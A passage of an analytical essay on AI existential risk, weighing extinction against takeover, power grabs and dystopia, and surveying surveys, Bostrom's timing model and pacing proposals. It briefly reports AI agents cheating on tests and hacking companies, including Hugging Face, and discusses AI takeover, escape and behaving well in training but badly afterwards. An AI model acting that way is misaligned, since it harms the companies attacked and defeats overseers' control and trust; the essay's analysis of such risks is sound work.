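or just under 20%. The research has reduced the total by less than two percentage points, about half of what it would have achieved without the side effect. *Success without dignity* makes a related point, that even after people have aligned AI of roughly human ability, the world would probably change so much that almost any outcome would remain possible.

Correlation between the dangers makes the total risk smaller, and it can also make that risk easier to reduce. If a reckless race is behind several dangers, preventing the race would reduce all of them. Dangers with separate causes would have to be tackled separately, with the same money and people divided among them. Better security at AI companies might have several benefits. Constantin reports Christiano's worry that if American companies slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models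 or methods and race ahead. Preventing theft would make a slowdown safer and would also keep powerful systems away from people who might use them to seize power.

Christiano thinks developers can do a lot on their own by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. But he thinks reducing the danger to an acceptable level would require national and international coordination. His view supports the third premise, although if he is right, some of the most useful work may be political rather than technical.

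Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite establish that AI safety should be a priority, because fighting a disease or preventing a war might do more good for the same effort. The argument does show that people can't dismiss AI safety just because they think extinction is unlikely. To show that AI safety deserves more money than malaria, one would also need to know how much risk each extra dollar removes.

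### If extinction is a one-in-a-million risk

Achiam did give the one-in-a-million figure that another researcher attributed to him. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying it is the chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. In the same list of claims, Achiam says only that the chance over the next hundred years is much less than 100%.

Achiam considers existential risk real but unlikely and wants people to reduce it. He has called LeCun's style of optimism "jarring and indefensible". He also finds it moderately plausible that humanity will gradually turn into something else, and complains that most discussions ignore this possibility. In one of his examples, people ask a helpful, aligned AI to solve a scientific problem, and the solution lets them build a superweapon. He expects AI to gain power without having to seize it, because companies want systems that can make decisions with little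 or no human oversight.

With about 8.2 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 8,200 expected deaths. Road accidents kill that many people in two or three days. Setting aside future generations, this would justify some work on preventing extinction but would hardly make it a global priority. How much of the broader argument still holds depends on why the person's estimate is so low.

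Someone who thinks people are too numerous and too scattered for anything to kill them all could still accept Christiano's entire 46%, and almost nothing in the argument would change for them. Even his figures for mass death don't require extinction, since a catastrophe that killed six billion people would leave over two billion alive.

Someone else might think extinction is very unlikely because alignment will turn out to be easy. That gives them a reason to lower their estimate for takeover too, but not for power grabs, since plotters need AI that obeys them. If the 8% for takeover in the earlier example fell to zero, the total risk from the pandemic and the dictatorship would still be 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, similarly worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using AI to oppress, hurt and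 kill others.

The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks AI will never be much more capable than it is now. Takeover, gradual disempowerment and a coup by robot soldiers all require more powerful systems, so all three risks would be lower. Surveillance, cyberattacks and some help with biological weapons would still be dangerous, but this person could reasonably regard them as ordinary problems for the police and regulators.

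However, they would need to be very sure of their view. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could understand AI well enough to justify odds of one in a million, though he finds the figure less strange for a narrow event such as everyone being dead by 2032. Suppose a person is 99% sure of the reasoning behind their estimate, and would put the risk of extinction at 5% if that reasoning turned out to be wrong. Their overall estimate should then be at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher than one in a million. If the other outcomes had a combined probability of 20% whenever the reasoning failed, the same 1% of doubt would add only 0.2 percentage points to their probability. This person would therefore still have to be persuaded that AI can become far more powerful before the list of outcomes gave them much reason to worry.

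## How much worse extinction is than other catastrophes

Research on AI can't settle how bad a ruined future with survivors would be compared with extinction, because people disagree about why extinction would be bad.

Parfit (1984) gave the best-known answer at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

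This is hard to accept if only the deaths matter. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill only 82 million more. But Parfit pointed out that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If all that time were a single day, civilisation so far would have lasted about half a second. If some people survived the first war, humanity might still have the rest of that time.

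Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret the loss of future people's happiness. The other group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries.

He was right that most people see it differently. Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Most wanted to prevent extinction but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, perhaps because they thought about the species instead of the individual deaths.

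In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese respondents thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. Between 7% and 9% thought it would be good. When Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth, just behind law and order. In another of the surveys, the median American put the risk this century at 5% but said it would have to reach 30% to become society's top priority.

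Parfit's argument also depends on the future being long. An online *Summary* of work by Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-seeking proofs, describes a challenge to this assumption. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the expected number of centuries it survives is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Removing this century's risk raises that to 5, a gain of one century instead of ten million. Thorstad tries adding longer-lasting effects, higher risk or centuries that grow more valuable, but finds that none of these alone makes reducing existential risk by far the best use of resources. Parfit's conclusion is safer if the risk stays close to zero once humanity has survived AI, which might be true but needs its own argument.

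### Why a permanent dystopia might be as bad

If extinction is bad mainly because it destroys the future, anything else that destroys the future is bad for the same reason. Bostrom and Ord therefore class a permanent dystopia with extinction. Ord describes such a dystopia as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

A permanent dystopia could be less bad than that. If people under a permanent dictatorship still fell in love, raised children and lived long, healthy lives, the future would keep some of its value, and extinction would be worse.

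People had a version of this argument during the Cold War, when they debated whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) considers the comparison too narrow because it ignores people in other countries and, above all, the effects of nuclear war on future generations. A conquered country can also hope to become free again, as much of Eastern Europe did in 1989. AI weakens this reason for preferring domination to death, because it could lock the domination in permanently.

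### If AI carries on without us

Parfit's second war would leave the Earth without any civilisation, perhaps for ever, whereas an AI takeover might leave a thriving civilisation that isn't ours. Misaligned AIs could build factories and spread to other stars whether humans were dead, living in shelters, or comfortable but powerless. The future could be equally long in each case, so the important difference would be whether humans or AIs shape it.

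In 2026, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance that an event will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He expects AI to spread through space in essentially all futures where it disempowers humanity. If a biological catastrophe killed every human, he thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve.

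The 50% includes events that change the future for the better, so it isn't a p(doom). MacAskill accepts that the figure should be lower if it includes only events whose effects people can predict, though he doesn't think this changes the comparison. The figure of under 1% seems more doubtful. Readers asked whether he had allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise) or for weapons not yet invented.

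Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes similar guesses. It gives a chance of over 50% that nonhuman life would develop civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out, and about 50% that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If these guesses are right, the universe would lose less value from human extinction than Parfit supposed. But life on Earth has existed for billions of years and has produced only one species that builds cities, so a replacement is far from certain.

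Even the meaning of "extinction" is unclear. In *Discussion Thread*, members of an online forum debated whether it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. The organisers defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. One participant concluded that, under this definition, most work on AI risk counts as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, even if the risk is that all humans die. Another refused to use the definition because it would not count an AI that killed everyone as causing extinction. The organisers then suggested counting AIs as survivors only if they were conscious or morally valuable. A third participant objected that people would have to agree on what is valuable before they could agree on who was extinct.

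### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers, S and F. S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F is the expected value of the future if humanity does so, as a share of the best future that people could feasibly achieve.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The future is then worth 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The gains are

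surviving: (1 − S) × F = 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

flourishing: S × (1 − F) = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

or 2 points and 72 points, a ratio of 36. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the entire risk of catastrophe.

Other inputs give very different ratios. The first four rows below use figures from MacAskill and Forethought, and the last two are for people who disagree with them.

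| Chance of survival (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Points lost by failing to survive | Points lost by failing to flourish | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.4 |

The two losses are equal when S equals F, and failing to flourish is the bigger problem when S is higher than F. Survival matters more for someone almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, who would be near the fifth row, and for someone on the sixth row, who is optimistic about what survivors will do.

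MacAskill gives F a low figure even though he thinks the future could be wonderful by today's standards. He and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is hard if the island is small and the crew can't navigate. A society could end disease and poverty but still make one enormous moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. If the value of a future is the product of several factors, getting halfway on three of them achieves only an eighth of what was possible. F also depends on how value grows with a civilization's size. Someone who thinks one galaxy of happy people is nearly as good as a billion such galaxies might put F at 90%.

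The calculation compares survival with flourishing, not extinction with everything else. In 2025, MacAskill counted permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, even if people lived through it. In 2026, he instead treated an AI takeover as a change in the future's value. Forethought puts the boundary between the two categories at 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future, so a takeover that preserved even 1% of that value would belong under flourishing. Reclassifying such takeovers could change the ratio a lot without changing anyone's beliefs about AI.

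Forethought also argues that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose a well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk, and that we are equally likely to be in either. F is 10% on average. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they saved the badly run world, and the expected F falls to

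0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Saving the world would therefore be worth only about a fifth as much as it first seemed.

### Whether anyone can improve the far future

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would achieve. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two differences roughly cancel out. If we combine the extremes of these ranges with the ratios above, flourishing could be anywhere from about 0.2 (1.9 × 10 / 100) to about 98,000 (9,801 × 100 / 10) times as good a cause as survival. With so much uncertainty, MacAskill's conclusion that the two are "in the same ballpark" is easier to defend than any particular multiple.

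Most people badly want to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies, but hardly anyone would pay to make sure distant galaxies are divided fairly. Also, a single company can do alignment research, whereas rights for digital minds and rules for settling space need laws and probably treaties.

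MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the argument that we can leave these problems to AI, because an aligned superintelligence would solve them better than we can and a misaligned one would make our preparations useless. They accept that this often greatly reduces the value of early work, but what remains after a 90% reduction can still be large. Some decisions, including who controls a superintelligence and what values it has, must also be made before it could make them for us. The two also note that work on AI takeover seemed almost hopeless a decade ago.

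But new fields take years to produce results, and Forethought thinks work on flourishing looks better if general AI is at least three years away. If Christiano is right that, without a slowdown, superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, much of this work could come too late.

A participant in *Discussion Thread* makes a different objection, that extinction may be the only event whose effects will predictably last through most of the future. Attempts to improve people's values or institutions might make no difference after a few centuries. Another participant is uncomfortable doing more than making sure there is a future, because visions of it that seemed unobjectionable a hundred years ago would probably look bad now. MacAskill shares this worry about fixed visions and would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a safe society with many moral views and careful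 ways of making decisions, which could find its own way to something better. This goal is vague, but it gives a reason to prevent a permanent dictatorship even if we don't know what an ideal society looks like.

*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that the approach becomes unattractive when extinction risk is very high. The multiplication still works in principle if humanity has a 1% chance of surviving and someone can make the surviving futures a hundred times better, but that person would have to plan for a few unlikely futures that might look nothing like what they expect.

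### Counting only people alive today

Everything so far assumes that it matters whether future people exist. According to person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. On the narrowest version, only people alive today matter. This reverses Parfit's ranking, because the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. An AI takeover that killed half of humanity would be about half as bad as extinction, and one that left everybody alive and comfortable but powerless might be tolerable.

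One participant in the same debate holds such a view. They don't think existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, so they would not consider it a great moral catastrophe if humans died out because of falling birth rates.

Parfit found a serious problem with this kind of reasoning. Suppose a policy chosen today leads to a cruel regime in two hundred years. The policy also changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. The regime's victims would never have existed under another policy, so if their lives are still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit was sure there was an objection to such policies but admitted he had not found a principle to explain it.

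A person-affecting view can still give some weight to the future, because many people alive today want humanity to continue. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

In Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out what the interests of existing people imply for AI. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, therefore increases life expectancy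 compared with never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, describes the paper as arguing that superintelligence is worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" of killing the species, which greatly understates the risks it could justify.

Of course, people can also wait for better safety research. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

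(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, humanity should wait about nine years and then accept a 19% chance that everyone dies. If research halves the risk each year, humanity should wait about four years, until the risk is about 3%.

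Bostrom's refinements, such as giving less weight to distant years or assuming that extra years gradually become less valuable, usually change the best delay without making it very long. He expects safety research to progress fastest once developers can study the actual system, so he suggests moving quickly towards general AI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects.

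The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). Another critic imagines a deal that kills 97% of people now and gives the other 3% an extra 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise slightly, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, but almost anyone would refuse. Bostrom could answer that sharing a risk equally is fairer than sacrificing most people for the rest. But the surgery comparison has a similar problem, because a patient agrees to an operation, whereas most of humanity would have no say in whether to take the risk with AI.

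The result also depends on people having no other way to live much longer. Bostrom grants that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a far longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are to arrive without superintelligence.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't claim to have found the best policy overall. The preface to the online version says that the paper leaves out the impersonal perspective, which includes all possible future generations. A reply in the discussion under the paper suggests treating the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics.

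The impersonal perspective supports almost the opposite conclusion about waiting. Ord estimates that humanity loses only about one part in five billion of its potential with each year of delay, as galaxies move out of reach. If nothing else went wrong in the meantime, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 0.01 × 5 billion = 50 million years, even though everyone alive today would be dead long before it ended. Two people who agree completely about the risks of AI could therefore still disagree about whether to wait ten years.

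### Survival that is worse than extinction

Parfit's argument and MacAskill's calculation both assume that the future is worth having. A few participants in *Discussion Thread* expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness. If F is negative, raising the chance of survival makes things worse. Another participant, a negative utilitarian who thinks only suffering ultimately matters, sees nothing bad about extinction itself.

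How much worse extinction is than other catastrophes depends heavily on how much weight suffering gets. MacAskill tentatively gives it 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. A future with nine units of happiness for every unit of suffering is good if suffering counts four times as much (9 − 4 = 5), but worse than nothing if it counts ten times as much (9 − 10 = −1). MacAskill expects suffering to be rarer than missed chances for happiness, so he still tends to favour making good futures better.

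It doesn't follow that anyone should try to cause extinction. One participant in the debate asked why a pessimist wouldn't, and another answered that it would mean breaking good rules, such as not lying or killing people. Human extinction also might not end suffering. Wild animals could go on suffering for millions of years, and aliens with worse values might settle the space humans left empty.

JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, argues that longtermists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, are biased towards their own species. Longtermists treat effects on the far future as a central moral concern. JKM guesses that humanity has done more harm than good so far because of factory farming. If so, JKM argues, an impartial person can't simply assume that humans should survive, stay in charge and give AI their values. Losing control to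 AI would be bad only if humans would have created a better future than the AI. JKM says current AIs seem nicer than people, but accepts that an AI could behave well in training and badly after a takeover.

Impartiality can lead to conclusions that few people would accept. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström cites an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If pleasure were the only good, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to convert all available matter into the form that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are inefficient at this, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for people. This would let people alive today keep everything they have at very little loss from a utilitarian's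 point of view.

A reader of JKM's post replied that they are very happy for longtermists to favour humans. JKM was disappointed, and asked who could be impartial if effective altruists couldn't. But many people feel a loyalty to humanity that doesn't depend on humans being the best species to run the world, much as parents don't love their children for being better than other children. That loyalty gives them a reason to resist an AI takeover even if the AI would run the world better.

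## What the distinction changes in AI safety priorities

People who disagree about why extinction would be bad can still agree that an AI takeover is worth preventing. In his notes on fatalities for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of killing everyone "probably shouldn't alter your actions much". Humanity loses control either way, and he expects that to make the future much worse.

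### When the chance of extinction matters

Greenblatt limits this claim to "typical worldviews", and it depends on how bad it would be to survive under AI rule. Count extinction as a loss of 1, and let d be the loss from a takeover that people survive. If a takeover has a probability q of killing everyone, its expected loss is

q + (1 − q) × d

For someone who mainly wants humans to shape the long-run future, d might be 0.9. Raising q from 10% to 90% then increases the loss only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.99. For someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive, d might be 0.1, and the same change in q increases the loss almost fivefold, from 0.19 to 0.91. Even this person would prevent a takeover at either value of q if doing so had no downside.

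But prevention takes resources, so q can matter a lot when people have to choose which danger to reduce. Suppose that, for the same money, a funder can reduce the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point or the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 1.5 points, and considers a dictatorship, or a takeover with survivors, half as bad as extinction. The work on dictatorship is then worth as much as reducing the chance of extinction by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points. The work on takeover is worth 0.55 points if q is 10% and 0.95 if q is 90%, so the funder's best choice depends on q.

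The same is true when safety delays the benefits of AI. Suppose waiting a year reduces the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point, but superintelligence would have prevented half of that year's 62 million deaths. The delay then costs 31 million lives. If we ignore takeovers that kill only some people, the delay saves

0.01 × 0.90 × 8.2 billion ≈ 74 million lives

in expectation if q is 90%, but only about 8 million if q is 10%. Someone who counts only people alive today should accept the delay in the first case and refuse it in the second. Someone who cares mostly about the far future would probably accept it in both.

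Some work could also make a takeover less deadly without preventing it, perhaps by giving AI systems a slight preference for keeping people alive. Such work is much more valuable if q is 90%. Greenblatt's claim is therefore useful for deciding whether takeover is worth worrying about, but less useful for dividing a budget.

### How priorities have moved

Some people who work on existential risk have started to give more weight to dangers that would leave humanity alive. Before the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was, and the median estimate was 25%. They also asked where the field should put its resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

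Respondents' ratings averaged +0.78 for work on power grabs, which the organisers called "AI-enabled human takeover", +0.51 for work on making the future go well, and −0.14 for work on misaligned AI takeover. 73% wanted more or much more work on power grabs. People who expected general AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. When respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields that most deserved significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, and many more chose advocacy and policy.

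Jan Kulveit, who helped name gradual disempowerment, thought the guests came from one intellectual circle. He also objected that the organisers had given them a reading list featuring memos by prominent people about power grabs, then reported their answers as agreement among leaders in the field. The organisers accepted that the agenda and some of the most popular memos emphasised power grabs. But they said attendees' votes soon determined which memos appeared first, and they thought many people had answered before reading any.

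Kulveit also found the question ambiguous. Someone who wants the whole field to grow can answer "more" for everything, but someone dividing a fixed budget has to answer "less" for something. An average of −0.14 is too close to zero to show that attendees had turned against alignment work. The ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the +0.78, because it also applied to the other dangers, which scored lower. But the reading list may have raised that score.

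Hutchinson (2026) collected explanations for the shift in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* One is that alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago. AI systems now understand vague requests quite well, and when their goals differ from ours, people can often understand why, as when a model cheats to finish a task. More researchers also work on alignment, so each additional researcher may add less.

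Another explanation is the speed of progress. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan a coup, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. At today's pace, a few ambitious people can see what is coming and prepare to control it before governments catch up. Hutchinson adds that the US government seems to respect the separation of powers less than people had expected.

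Some of the causes may have little to do with evidence. Struggles for control of AI companies have made ambition easier to picture, and many potential allies find a power grab more believable than extinction. Hutchinson therefore now gives non-extinction risks somewhat more priority, but worries about following fashion and still suspects that little besides extinction would have predictable effects in the distant future. One reader replied that if settling space permanently protected humanity from extinction, it might also make other things permanent, such as values and institutions.

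In another reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill shared his own survey from the same summit. He asked 16 attendees where they would send a highly capable person who could do well in any area. They ranked concentration of power first and misaligned AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and cooperate tied for third with governance after the arrival of general AI, and biological risk came fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. His survey also can't independently confirm the larger one, since the respondents came from the same event.

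His reason for the shift was that AI safety still gets perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour as work on AI-enabled concentration of power. Someone could therefore think misalignment is several times more important than power grabs and still send the next researcher to work on power grabs, because more of the obvious projects there remain undone.

The survey and Hutchinson's essay came before July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The hack makes progress on alignment look less reassuring. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Attendees might answer the survey differently today.

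### Measures that help against several dangers

Often nobody has to choose between dangers, because one measure reduces several of them. Other measures reduce one danger and increase another.

| Measure | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on power grabs | Effect on misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and audits | Can reveal misaligned behaviour | Can reveal secret loyalties | Can show which models help with weapons |
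| Openness about how companies train AI | Lets outsiders check for unsafe methods | Makes secret loyalties harder to hide | May help people build dangerous systems |
| Security against theft | Makes it harder for an AI to escape | Stops thieves, but not a company's own leaders | Keeps dangerous models away from them |
| The option to slow down | Gives alignment research more time | Gives lawmakers more time | Gives defenders more time |
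| A single central project | Removes the race | Gives one group the best AI | Leaves fewer places to steal from |
| Freely downloadable models | Makes unsafe models hard to recall | Spreads power | Gives everyone access |

Even measures that help against several dangers need careful design. Tests for misalignment, for example, would not necessarily reveal secret loyalties, so auditors would have to look for those separately.

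*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, recommends openness because it would make it much harder for companies to hide secret loyalties in systems that governments and armies rely on. But full openness would also destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and cost the United States much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited arrangement, in which outside auditors see information that the public can't. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the proposal to delay superintelligence but supports its ideas of telling the public more about training and narrowing the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they sell.

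Open-weight models, which anyone can download, involve a clearer trade-off. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, credits them with preventing concentration of power but recommends them only alongside strong defences against misuse. A country might accept the added risk of misuse if it fears a dictator more than a homemade pathogen.

Centralising AI development could make an AI takeover less likely but a human dictatorship more likely. A project without competitors can pause without losing its lead, and governments have only one place to monitor. But whoever runs the project has sole access to the most capable AI, which they could use to stage a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competing companies create a 20% risk of AI takeover and a 5% risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that a central project would change these to 12% and 15%.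 If the two can't both happen, the total risk rises from 25% to 27%. But if a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, the risk of extinction through takeover falls from 5% to 3%. On these numbers, someone who counts only extinction would favour the central project, while someone who thinks takeover and dictatorship are equally bad would oppose it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

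On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They wanted the option, because a company that slows down alone risks losing to less careful rivals. By early August, Willison had counted 1,324 signatures.

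The open letter from frontier lab employees doesn't mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a deliberate and sensible choice, since people could sign without agreeing about how bad things might get. Neel Nanda, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more without giving a time period, signed it. So did Joshua Achiam, who puts the risk at about one in a million over the next ten years. Both want the option to pace frontier AI development, though their estimates differ by a factor of around 100,000.

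Most signatories are people close to the technology, but only a minority of such people signed. According to a count quoted by Mowshowitz, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI also helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so employees of those two companies were not defying their employers by signing.

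Nate Soares objected that the signatories' vague wording hides a disagreement about what the time is for. They want time to "address emerging risks", which could mean preventing more hacks like the one in July, or preventing machines from replacing humanity. Better security and oversight might be enough to prevent hacks, but Soares thinks they would be useless against a superintelligence that improves itself, and that the only safe response is not to build one. People who agree on having a way to slow AI development may therefore disagree about when to use it and when to stop using it.

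Others fear how powerful an international body would be if it could stop AI development everywhere, and some critics saw the statement as a step towards global tyranny. Daniel Faggella, a supporter, accepted that tyranny and lock-in are a terrible extreme, but said that releasing uncontrollable AI in every direction is another. The statement doesn't specify who would control such a body, which is probably the most important question for anyone worried about power grabs.

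State politicians have reached a similar position for more immediate reasons. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers from several states call for coordinated pacing. They cite AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies, and they warn about digital infrastructure and other essential systems, concerns that don't depend on believing AI will cause extinction.

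### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more detailed plan. *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team recommends this future but does not predict it. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and still sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does.

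The plan depends on controlling computer chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and that most existing ones are in enormous data centres. The two governments would track down about 98.5% of the existing chips, move them to licensed sites and let each other's inspectors monitor their use. In the mid-2030s, they would pause development once AI was about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of copies of that AI would then work on alignment while guards, monitors and other AIs kept them contained.

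The deal Kokotajlo proposes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* is meant to address several dangers at once: loss of control, concentration of power, war between great powers, unemployment and misuse. Companies would publish almost everything about their research so that others could catch up and nobody would have a monopoly. Each country would regulate its own companies instead of handing control to a global regulator. New data centres would be destroyed if the deal collapsed, so that a renewed race would not start with far more computing power.

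From an impersonal point of view, even a delay of millions of years might be worthwhile if nothing else went wrong, but Alexander lists things that could go wrong within decades. Arms treaties often collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could secretly build superintelligence with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, which the team thinks would take somewhat more than a decade. Chips and methods would keep improving until small groups could do the same. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also remain possible throughout the delay. Alexander therefore favours a delay of decades rather than centuries.

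The plan's openness is a problem for more pessimistic people, while those more worried about a coup see secrecy as part of the danger. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which could kill everyone. The commenter puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if AI research continues roughly as it has, and wants to stop researchers from sharing their discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Lukas Finnveden asked how the deal could survive if both governments knew the secret method and each could use it without the other noticing.

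The plan also includes a tradeoff its designers openly accept. Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI is aligned, they give it final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making policy. If a president attempted a coup, the AI would refuse to help. This could be excellent protection against a power grab, but only if the alignment work has succeeded. If it hasn't, people would have given a misaligned AI control of the weapons.

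### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Lazar and colleagues answered that other AI risks were just as important and much more urgent. They argued that people would be able to use AI to do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also warned that the executives who signed were the people best placed to gain power from AI, and that the regulation those executives had proposed would strengthen their position.

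They then argued that the companies should shut down their data centres at once if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If the danger was further off, society should first deal with harms that had already begun, such as growing inequality. In 2023, they could reasonably assume that most signatories thought the danger was further off. That assumption is less safe now, because Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown. The companies have still not shut down their data centres, which the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories blame on competition. The warning about power has held up better, since people at an existential-risk summit now rank concentration of power first.

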